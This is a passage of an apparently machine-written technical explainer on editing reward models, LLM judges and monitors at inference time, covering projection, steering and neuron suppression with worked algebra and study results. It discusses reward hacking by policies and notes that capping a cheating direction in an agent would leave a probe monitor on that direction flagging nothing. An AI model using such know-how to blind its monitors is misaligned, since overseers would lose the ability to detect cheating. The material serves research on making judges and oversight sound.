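# Editing the judge instead of the policy: inference-time interventions on reward models and monitors

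## How judges produce scores and what it means to edit one

A judge is a model that scores the output of another AI system, called the policy, which is usually a language model. Developers rely on judges because people can read only a small share of a policy's output. They use the scores to decide which answers to keep, which examples to train on and which actions to block. Judges make systematic mistakes, and one way to correct these is to change the judge's activations, the values its network computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights.

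In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) gave a judge called FsfairX two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was long, used bold type and invented an "autumn hormone"; the other was short and correct. FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. When they held a small set of units in the network at constant values, the false answer's score fell to −3.1250 and the correct one's to −3.0625, which put the correct answer ahead. Length and bold type acted as spurious features, properties that change the judge's score but not the quality of the answer. Both gaps are tiny, and how much they matter depends on what a developer does with the scores.

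### Three kinds of judge

FsfairX is a reward model, which gives a prompt and a response one number. Builders usually make a reward model out of a language model. Such a network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer; the vector at a given layer and token is an activation. The reward model takes the activation h of the last token at the last layer and applies a linear head to it:

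r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. *CRISP* (2026), a study of reward models for cultural propriety, uses this form on two small Qwen3 models.

The training data are comparisons. A person sees two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a pair of scores into the probability of that choice:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

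Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no preference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single score, such as −3, therefore has no meaning on its own. In the autumn example, the formula gives the false answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred before the edit and a 48.4% chance after it.

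A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, asked their judges for a grade from 1 to 10. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) instead asks whether the response meets a stated criterion and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Other prompts show two responses and ask which is better. One widely copied prompt of this kind tells the judge not to let length influence it, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern of biases under strict and looser prompts, with and without written reasoning.

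The third kind is the monitor, a classifier that flags an output or an action when a score passes a threshold. The score may come from a separate model or from a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's own activations. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, fitted such a probe to transcripts of a coding agent, some of which showed the agent cheating on its tests. They read the probe at every token and noticed that its value swung sharply shortly before a cheat, so they asked whether the highest reading in a stretch of text predicts cheating better than the average. Monitoring was a side issue in that work. Most research on editing judges concerns reward models and language-model judges, and little has been published on editing monitors.

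### How a policy meets its judge

The simplest way to use a judge's scores is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no training, and the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

The scores can also produce training data. Shinoda and colleagues had a reward model score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and they labelled the top one "preferred" and the bottom one "rejected". They then trained the policy on those pairs with a method due to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO for short. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref. Its loss for a pair is

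−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and β a constant that controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The size of the judge's scores has dropped out. A narrow win and a wide one produce the same pair.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. The policy generates responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to maximise

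E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and a larger β holds the policy closer. This objective has an exact optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

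Because of that exponential, small gaps in score can produce large differences in probability. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used β = 0.02 in one training experiment. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either of the two autumn answers, the optimal policy at that β under the unedited scores is about 2.2 times as likely to give the false answer as the correct one. Under the edited scores, it is about 23 times as likely to give the correct answer as the false one. Real training only approaches the optimum, but it pushes the policy in the same direction.

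An edit that adds a constant to every response's score for a given prompt does not change the optimal policy, because the constant also appears in Z(x) and cancels. Multiplying every reward by a factor does change it, and Lamparth and colleagues note that this has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies, which a test that counts only correct rankings cannot detect.

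### Activations, directions and three edits

Steering means changing a model's activations during a run, without retraining, to change its output. Most methods start from a direction, a unit vector v in activation space taken to represent a feature such as length or hedging. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for finding one, a difference of means. Researchers run the model on examples with the feature and examples without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. For length in reward models, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared verbose and concise correct answers to the same school mathematics problems. The examples used to fit or test an edit form its labelled set, which is usually small.

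The dot product v·h, the component of the activation along v, measures how much of the feature the activation carries. The plainest edit ignores it and adds the same vector every time:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the edit strength. Xu and colleagues applied this edit at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. A positive α reproduced biased grades on clean answers, and a negative α moved the grades of biased answers back towards their original level.

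A projection edit removes the component instead:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. Fein and colleagues applied this edit just before the reward head, with α = 1 in nearly all their experiments. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls the α = 1 version directional ablation.

The last of the three replaces the component with a fixed value c:

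h′ = h − (v·h)v + cv

Shinoda and colleagues did this to single neurons, so each direction lined up with one coordinate. They set c to the neuron's median over 500 examples. They wanted the score each response would get if all responses had the same values for the spurious features. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes a larger replacement in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. It overwrites the output of whole heads with averages from at most 130 labelled examples.

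Some edits change the activation only when its component v·h is out of bounds. Meek and colleagues used a cap, which lowers v·h to a limit if it exceeds that limit, and a floor, which raises v·h to a limit if it is below that limit.

These operations predate their use on judges. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to detect a property such as gender, projects out the direction it used, and repeats until no linear classifier can find the property. The paper applies this to word vectors and to the input of a classifier's final linear layer, which corresponds to a reward model's head. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) adds vectors to selected attention heads, which raised a language model's share of truthful answers on a benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery,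 Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages activation differences over many contrasting pairs and adds the result with an adjustable multiplier. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) surveys later methods, which vary the strength of the intervention or confine it to part of the activation space.

### What a constant vector does to the scores

Adding one vector to every activation sounds like a strong intervention, but at the last layer of a reward model it changes very little. Put the edited activation into the linear head:

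r′ = w·(h + αv) + b = r + α(w·v)

The term α(w·v) does not depend on the response, so it shifts every score by the same amount and the differences between scores stay the same. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are therefore unchanged, best-of-N selects the same response, DPO trains on the same pairs, and the KL objective has the same optimal policy. Tuning α on labelled comparisons at this layer will show no effect at any strength.

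Adding a constant to every score can change which actions a thresholded monitor flags. Suppose a monitor with a linear head flags anything that scores above zero, and two actions score 0.4 and −0.2. An edit that adds 0.3 to every score gives 0.7 and 0.1. The order is the same, but the monitor now flags both actions. In general, the edited score r′ exceeds the threshold τ exactly when the original score r exceeds τ − α(w·v), so the edit is equivalent to moving the threshold. It catches more bad actions only by also flagging more harmless ones, and a developer could get the same result by changing the threshold directly.

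The derivation assumes that the activation goes straight into a linear head. If there is a normalisation step between them, the shift depends on the length of the activation vector and so varies between responses. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers transform it in ways that depend on the text, and rankings can change. Xu and colleagues allowed for this when they chose α by requiring the edited judge to preserve the order of the scores at least as well as a comparable change to the text did. A judge that gives whole-number grades can reorder responses even after a last-layer addition, because the added vector favours some grade tokens over others and changes the grades only of responses that were close to a boundary.

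Projection at the last layer changes rankings. The edited score is r − α(v·h)(w·v), and the amount subtracted grows with how strongly the feature is present in the response. If v represents length and the head rewards it, the scores of long answers fall more than those of short ones. Replacing the component with a fixed value c adds the constant c(w·v) to the fully projected score, so using a median instead of zero at this layer cannot change rankings. Shinoda and colleagues found that medians worked better than zeros, which is consistent with this because the neurons they changed were mostly in early layers, and much of the network still had to process the edited values.

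### How editing differs from the alternatives

Editing a judge changes the score it produces, which affects the policy only if someone uses that score for selection or training. Steering a policy directly changes the text it writes. The two can interfere when a monitor reads the policy's own activations. Meek and colleagues capped the cheating direction in the coding agent to reduce its reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task as intended). After the cap, a monitor that read the same direction at the same layer, with its threshold at the cap, would never flag anything, even if the agent were still cheating.

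Retraining a judge takes new data and gradient updates, and may alter its response to any input. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), usually needs less data than fine-tuning. It can use only modestly less computation. Panickssery and colleagues took ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one to compute a steering vector. More usefully, a developer can weaken or remove an edit without retraining. But editing requires access to the activations, which providers of closed models such as GPT-4.1 do not give.

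The line between editing and retraining is thin at the reward head. Full projection satisfies

w·(h − (v·h)v) = (w − (w·v)v)·h

so removing a direction from every activation gives the same scores as removing it once from the head's weights. *HARVE* (2026) takes the second course and edits only the head vector, with no gradient updates.

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character; at the common setting of 0.001, a thousand extra characters lower the score by one point. A more elaborate method uses regression to estimate how reward varies with length, then subtracts the estimate. Both methods need a feature that a program can count, and both apply the same correction to all responses of equal length. When Shinoda and colleagues applied the regression method to FsfairX, accuracy rose from 49.8% to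 80.1% on pairs where the worse answer was more polished, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer was more polished. Fein and colleagues argue that an internal edit does not require specifying how length and reward are related. It does depend on the fitted direction representing length rather than something that merely accompanied length in the examples.

### Agreement with labels and outputs beyond them

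Researchers normally test an edit on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of examples with trusted verdicts, and count how often the judge agrees with those verdicts. But a policy under optimisation writes different text, which Lamparth and colleagues call the policy-induced distribution. The exponential in the formula for the optimal policy shows how far this distribution can be from the test examples.

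Suppose the reference policy produces one odd kind of response once in a million draws, and the judge mistakenly scores it 0.3 above everything else. A labelled set of a few hundred examples will almost certainly contain no such response, so measuring the judge's agreement with the labels will almost certainly miss this error. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy's odds of producing such a response are e^15, or about 3.3 million, times the reference policy's, so these responses make up roughly three quarters of its output.

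An edit could remove that error, leave it unchanged or create it. It could also remove a bias that the labels cover but leave a correlated one for optimisation to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Better agreement with a few labels may therefore not show better judgement on outputs the labels do not cover.

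## Removing a bias direction at the reward model's last layer

The simplest edit that can change a reward model's rankings is a projection just before the reward head. It needs no training, and simple algebra shows in advance where it will help and where it will do damage. Fein and colleagues used it to make five reward models neutral about features such as length and hedging. *HARVE* used it on eight reward models to correct scores that favoured bad answers over good ones. These two aims call for different edit strengths.

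### Fitting the directions

Fein and colleagues began with pairs of texts that differ in one feature. For length, they had a language model attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 100 times. They kept one correct solution and had the same model write a longer version. The originals averaged 171 words and the rewrites 477. For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and compared it with the same answer without the hedge.

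They ran every text through the reward model and recorded the last token's activation at the last layer. With h⁺ for the activations of the verbose texts and h⁻ for those of the concise ones, the direction is

v = (mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)) / ‖mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)‖

Whatever the two groups share on average, such as the topic, cancels out. Whatever differs stays in, including anything the rewriting changed besides length.

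Removing several features at once takes one more step, because fitted directions overlap. If the length and hedging directions happened to be identical, subtracting each in turn would remove the same component twice and reverse its sign. Fein and colleagues avoided this with the Gram-Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first direction, subtracts from the second its component along the first, rescales the remainder to length one, and continues down the list. The resulting directions u₁, …, u_K are perpendicular, and the edit is

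h′ = h − α Σₖ (uₖ·h)uₖ

HARVE starts from matched pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one that contains a deliberate flaw. It keeps only the pairs in which the reward model scored the hacked response higher. For each category of flaw, it averages the difference in activations, h(hacked) − h(good), over these pairs and rescales the result to length one. It then puts the directions for three or four categories in the columns of a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which yields perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space. If U is the matrix of those vectors, P = UUᵀ projects any activation onto that space. Gram-Schmidt would produce different vectors but the same P, and therefore the same scores.

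The restriction to fooled pairs matters. For any pair, w·(h(hacked) − h(good)) is the gap between the two scores. If a reward model mostly scores the hacked responses lower, the average difference over all pairs points against w, and removing that direction would remove a penalty on the flaw. This was a risk for InternLM2-reward-20B on answers padded with legal jargon. The cosine between its head vector and the direction was −0.50 when the direction was computed from all the training pairs and +0.32 when it was computed from only the fooled ones.

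Across all models and categories, the filter raised the average cosine from −0.05 to +0.24. *HARVE* takes this as evidence that fooled pairs isolate what the reward model wrongly rewards, but selecting pairs with a positive score gap guarantees a positive cosine even if the differences are random noise. The filter also leaves only 3 to 20 pairs per direction, nine on average, so chance differences between the texts can skew the direction.

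### Two edits, one operation

Fein and colleagues changed the activations, while HARVE changed the head. The equivalence of these two edits holds for several directions and any strength, not just for one direction at α = 1. A projection matrix is symmetric, so w·(Ph) = (Pw)·h, and therefore

w·(h − αPh) = w·h − α(Pw)·h = (w − αPw)·h

Editing the head adds no computation when the model runs, but editing activations makes it easier to apply the correction to only some inputs.

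The middle expression also shows that the edit always subtracts a multiple of (Pw)·h from the score, so the score changes along the single direction Pw, however many directions go into P. HARVE describes reward hacking as a multidimensional structure, which may be true of the activations. But at a linear head, fitting four directions instead of one only changes which single direction the edit removes.

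The algebra also gives α an exact meaning. For any fitted direction v in the space, Pv = v, so the edited head w′ satisfies

w′·v = (1 − α)(w·v)

Since v is proportional to the difference between two group averages, the edit multiplies the average score gap between the groups by 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the gap halves, and at α = 1 the verbose and concise examples used for fitting have the same average score. Above 1 the gap changes sign, so the reward model penalises a feature it used to reward.

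Fein and colleagues aimed for equal average scores, but HARVE needs good responses to score higher than hacked ones. At α = 1, the good and hacked responses in the fooled pairs have the same average score, and the good ones move ahead only when α exceeds 1. HARVE chose α separately for each model using validation results. As expected from this argument, all eight chosen values were above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50.

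### When the correction overshoots

A reward model with two-dimensional activations shows the danger. The first coordinate measures quality, the second measures length, and the head is w = (1.0, 0.6), so a longer answer scores higher than a shorter one of equal quality. Removing the length direction with strength α changes the head to (1.0, 0.6 − 0.6α). The table gives the scores of two pairs of answers.

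| Answer | Activation | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: short and right | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Question 1: long and wrong | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.04 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Question 2: long and right | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Question 2: short and wrong | (0.7, 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without the edit, the long wrong answer to the first question scores highest. Full projection ranks the right answer first on both questions. At α = 2.5, the head is (1.0, −0.9), and the short wrong answer to the second question scores higher than the long right one, a mistake the unedited model did not make. This error appears once α exceeds 2.

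On the first question, meanwhile, the right answer's lead keeps growing, from −0.18 to 0.30 to 1.02. A developer who tuned α only on questions like it would see no reason to stop. The damage shows up only on pairs where the better answer has more of the feature, so a labelled set needs both kinds of pair.

### What projection did to five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were recent models with about 0.6 or 8 billion parameters, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, which they call AllenAI-Llama-8B. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa. They first measured how often each model scored a correct math solution above an incorrect one, using first the concise version of the correct solution and then the verbose one.

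DeBERTa had the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It ranked the correct solution higher 49.5% of the time when that solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Projecting out the bias direction changed these figures to 45.8% and 46.6%. This removed almost all of the length bias, but the model still could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and its earlier 83.7% had come from rewarding length.

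The newer models had the opposite bias. Their builders had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and the models gave correct solutions lower scores for being verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the correct solution higher 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Projection raised its accuracy on verbose solutions to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones nearly unchanged. The same formula corrects both biases because the amount it subtracts, α(v·h)(w·v), takes its sign from w·v. A fixed length penalty would have made the newer models worse. Projection helped Skywork-Llama-8B much less, raising its accuracy on verbose solutions only from 67.7% to 69.8%.

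Projection gave more even results for hedging, but with a less obvious drawback. Before projection, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the penalty was within four points of zero on every model. However, a good judge should still score the direct version higher when the answer is right and the judge can recognize that it is. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it scored the direct version higher 100% of the time before projection and 59.9% after. On questions it got wrong, the figure fell from 100% to 50.8%. Projection therefore removed the excessive penalty on hedging, but also most of the preference for direct answers, which was correct on the questions the model could answer.

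To check for wider damage, Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a general test of whether a reward model picks the best response. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, stayed at 70.1% after the hedging edit, and was 69.3% with several edits combined. The largest drops from the length edit were about two points, on DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B. Their statistical test rules out a loss of more than five points, a generous margin given that the top five models on the leaderboard differ by about that much.

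Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. For one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. With β unchanged, the edited model would give reinforcement learning a much weaker signal.

On the same benchmark, which tests the length direction outside the mathematics data it was fitted on, removing the direction lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 on DeBERTa. The correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 on AllenAI-Llama-8B and rose slightly on the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues interpret these increases as a sign that the removal undid an excessive penalty on length. That fits the mathematics results, but a raw correlation cannot confirm it, because longer responses may also be better.

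They also tested best-of-N selection, the closest of their tests to actual use. They fitted a new length direction for open-ended prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, they compared the responses chosen by the edited and unedited versions of each model, using a length-adjusted win rate. The edited DeBERTa won 54.4% of the time, and the three edited Skywork models won between 51.5% and 51.8%. The edit made selection worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which won only 46.2% of the time, even though the edit had brought its correlation between reward and length within each prompt closer to zero.

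When reward models chose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, the projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. The projection helped most where the original bias was large, and it did little for modern reward models on the one best-of-N test with checkable answers. When Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the projection, it still raised their measure of true quality on four of the five models.

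### No single strength suits every model

Fein and colleagues varied α in only one experiment, which tested stated confidence. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the model had identified the correct answer. A well-calibrated reward model gives "high" the top score mainly on questions it gets right, which makes the correlation large.

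| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection more than doubled the correlation on the two Qwen models and cut it by more than half on the two Llama models, which had started out best calibrated. At α = 1.5 the correlation was close to zero on every model. Fein and colleagues suggest that a strongly biased model rewards high confidence regardless of the answer, so removing the direction reveals information that the bias had hidden. In a model without that bias, the direction itself carries the information. The right strength therefore depends on how the judge uses the feature, and a developer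 can find that out only by testing with labelled answers.

### What HARVE gained and lost

*HARVE* includes a benchmark, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented court case, a missing element of a legal test or the removal of a necessary "likely". Three law students checked the pairs. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length alone cannot explain a wrong preference. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of instruction following.

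Before editing, the eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs on average, but accuracy was far lower for some flaws. When the flaw was the removal of hedges, the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

For each model, HARVE targeted the three or four legal categories on which it did worst in a training set of 157 pairs, set α with the help of 79 more, and tested on the remaining 967. The good answer's win rate on the targeted categories rose for every model. The paper's text gives the average gain as 21.1 points, though the scores it lists model by model average 24.0. On the other categories, the win rate rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points. (The text describes a rise on all eight.)

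HARVE also beat fine-tuning on the targeted categories, by 13.7 points according to the paper's text and 16.6 according to its listed scores. The fine-tuning was light, using LoRA (which trains small matrices added to the network) and keeping the reward head frozen. It trained on the same 157 pairs mixed with three or five times as many general ones. On InternLM2-reward-20B, the better of the two runs gained two points over no training. The comparison shows that editing makes good use of 157 examples, but not what fine-tuning could have achieved with a longer run or a trainable head.

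The edit's effects outside RewardHackBench are harder to judge. HARVE measured them only on the hard subset of *RM-Bench* (2024), which presents correct and subtly wrong responses in both plain and elaborate styles. In the hard subset, the correct response is the plain one. Seven of the eight models improved. RM-Mistral-7B, which had the highest edit strength (α = 2.50), rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. At that strength, the edit turns any reward the model gave along the fitted directions into a penalty one and a half times as large.

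On the hard subset, though, lowering the scores of elaborate answers nearly always helps, even when the correction goes too far. Overcorrection would show up on pairs where the elaborate answer is correct, like the second question in the worked example, but HARVE reports no results on them. When Shinoda and colleagues tried a regression correction on FsfairX, one of the same eight models, the harm occurred on pairs of this kind. HARVE also chose α partly based on RM-Bench results, so these scores are not a fully independent test.

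Even on this favourable subset, some scores fell. GRM-Llama-3.2's accuracy on mathematics dropped from 36.2% to 28.9%, while its accuracy on chat doubled from 31.8% to 64.3%. The smallest Skywork model lost seven points on code. InternLM2-reward-1.8B lost more than four points on chat and more than five on safety prompts that should be answered. On RewardHackBench itself, both Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-reward-20B lost almost five points at detecting errors in polished writing. The directions came from legal answers, and removing them evidently also removed something the models used for other tasks. HARVE did not use the edited models to select or train a policy.

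### Why useful signals go missing too

Quality and length had separate axes in the two-dimensional example, but they are less separate in real reward models. Some reward models have a labelled head for each of several attributes, and the heads' scores, all computed from the same activations, tend to be correlated. An informal audit of ArmoRM, which has 19 such heads, found a rank correlation of 0.94 between its helpfulness and correctness scores across 1,600 responses, and 0.86 between safety and honesty. The heads' weight vectors were close to perpendicular despite these correlations.

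These findings are compatible because correlation depends on the activations as well as the weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between two heads' scores is

Cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀΣw₂

Two heads' scores can be strongly correlated even when w₁·w₂ = 0, if the responses vary along directions that affect both scores. This is partly because, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out, a better response tends to improve on several attributes at once, so the attributes' scores should rise together.

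A reward model's separately labelled scores may not measure separate things. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. *RM-Bench* plotted the two scores against each other and found that correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, although the scores separated them in simpler cases.

This affects projection in two ways. First, setting α = 1 makes w′ perpendicular to v, but the edited score can still correlate with length because w′ᵀΣv need not be zero. This is one way the correlation on AllenAI-Llama-8B could rise after projection removed its length direction.

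The second concerns the fitted direction v, which tilts towards quality if the verbose examples are also slightly better than the concise ones. In the example above, suppose the fitted direction is (0.28, 0.96) instead of (0, 1), a tilt of about 16 degrees. Then w·v = 0.856, and full projection turns the head (1.0, 0.6) into (0.76, −0.22). The judge loses about a quarter of its weight on quality and starts to penalise length, even though α is only 1.

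HARVE measured such an overlap using a style direction built by comparing the longest good answers with the shortest. Its hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with this style direction. Removing only the style direction lowered the win rate on targeted categories by 0.8 points. Removing only the part of the hacking directions perpendicular to style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking directions raised it by 16.7. Most of the benefit thus depended on removing the flaw and the style together, and good answers also have style.

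In *BiasReducer*, a follow-up that shares three authors with HARVE, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose the direction differently. They trained a small network to produce a reading z of each attribute, such as length or confidence, and removed the covariance direction C = Cov(h, z) from the head. Since w·C = Cov(w·h, z), full removal makes the edited score linearly uncorrelated with the reading on the fitting data. Across five reward models, removing these directions raised accuracy by 6.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 15.7 on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and 6.0 on a test of judge biases. Removing the network's own directions for the attributes raised accuracy by about half a point on each benchmark.

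Using covariance does not separate length from quality, because it captures everything that varies with length, including quality. Liu and colleagues limited the harm by adjusting the strength of the edit, α. For each attribute, they chose the α that changed the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit. Compared with using α = 1 for every attribute, the gain was about three points larger on the style conflicts and two points larger on judge biases, but 1.5 points smaller on RM-Bench. The limit also gives the developer a reason to stop increasing α, which a search on fooled pairs alone does not provide.

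### Sycophancy

Full projection did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests an answer, and fitted a direction using replies that agree with the suggestion and replies that do not. They tracked two rates. Wrong agreement is how often a reward model that would otherwise favour the right answer favours the user's wrong one. Helpful agreement is how often a model that would otherwise favour a wrong answer favours the user's right one. A successful edit would lower wrong agreement without changing helpful agreement.

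Projection mostly lowered both wrong agreement and helpful agreement. On questions from the BigBench collection, Skywork-Qwen-8B's wrong agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures, with wrong agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

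This is largely because the direction was fitted to represent agreement, whether or not the user is correct. Subtracting it therefore lowers the scores of replies that agree with correct users as well as those that agree with mistaken ones. A more selective edit would need a direction that separates the two kinds of agreement, so Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find one, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Classifiers for distinguishing verbose from concise answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Those for distinguishing wrong agreement from helpful agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.77, and only one of the five exceeded 0.62. On most of these models, the last layer has no clean direction for a projection to remove.

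## Suppressing neurons and sparse features inside a reward model

Projection at the last layer has a predictable effect because only the linear head lies between the edit and the score. An edit in an early layer has to pass through all the later layers first. Call the rest of the network F, so that the score is r = F(h), where h now stands for the activations at the edited layer. A small change δ then gives

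F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + ∇F(h)·δ

At the last layer, the gradient ∇F(h) is the head vector w for every response. At earlier layers it differs between responses, so the same change δ can raise one score and lower another. When δ is large, the approximation becomes inaccurate. Researchers therefore have to run the edited model to measure the effect.

The size of an edit is a weak predictor of its effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes adding random changes to activations inside several language models. The size of a change correlated only weakly with its effect on the model's prediction error. Small changes often had large effects, and some large changes had almost none.

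Later layers can also offset an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The study weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured 81 units further on. Of these, 52 already counteracted the signal, and they did so less as it weakened, which made up for part of the loss. If reward models behave the same way, suppressing an early length signal will change the score by less than that signal's own contribution.

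### Choosing neurons by correlation

The edit that corrected the autumn-leaves scores is called CIRM, short for Causal Intervention for Reward Models. Shinoda and colleagues began with five features that a program can measure: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench, a general test of reward models, through the network and recorded every neuron's value at the last token. They then computed each feature's rank correlation with each neuron. They selected the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest, and replaced their values with medians.

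They allowed seven values of k for each feature, from 50 to 5,000, which makes 16,807 combinations. An automated search tried 100 of them on the same 500 examples. It selected 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and only 1,900, or 0.085%, for the larger FsfairX. Such neurons are concentrated in early layers, which suggests that the models register these features through shallow processing of the text.

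This selection rule always returns 2k neurons, however weak the correlations are. Even if none of GRM's about 1.2 million neurons carried information about a feature, the 5,000th-highest correlation over 500 examples would be about 0.12 by chance.

### The edit as a controlled direct effect

Shinoda and colleagues justify the edit with causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug's total effect includes the effect of the aspirin. To remove that part, a researcher can give every patient the same dose of aspirin and measure the difference between those who took the drug and those who did not, which is called the controlled direct effect.

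In a reward model, the response x takes the place of the drug, the score that of the patient's recovery, and the chosen neurons m that of the aspirin. An ordinary comparison of two responses measures the total effect, while CIRM holds the neurons at their medians m*:

Total effect = r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

Controlled direct effect = r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

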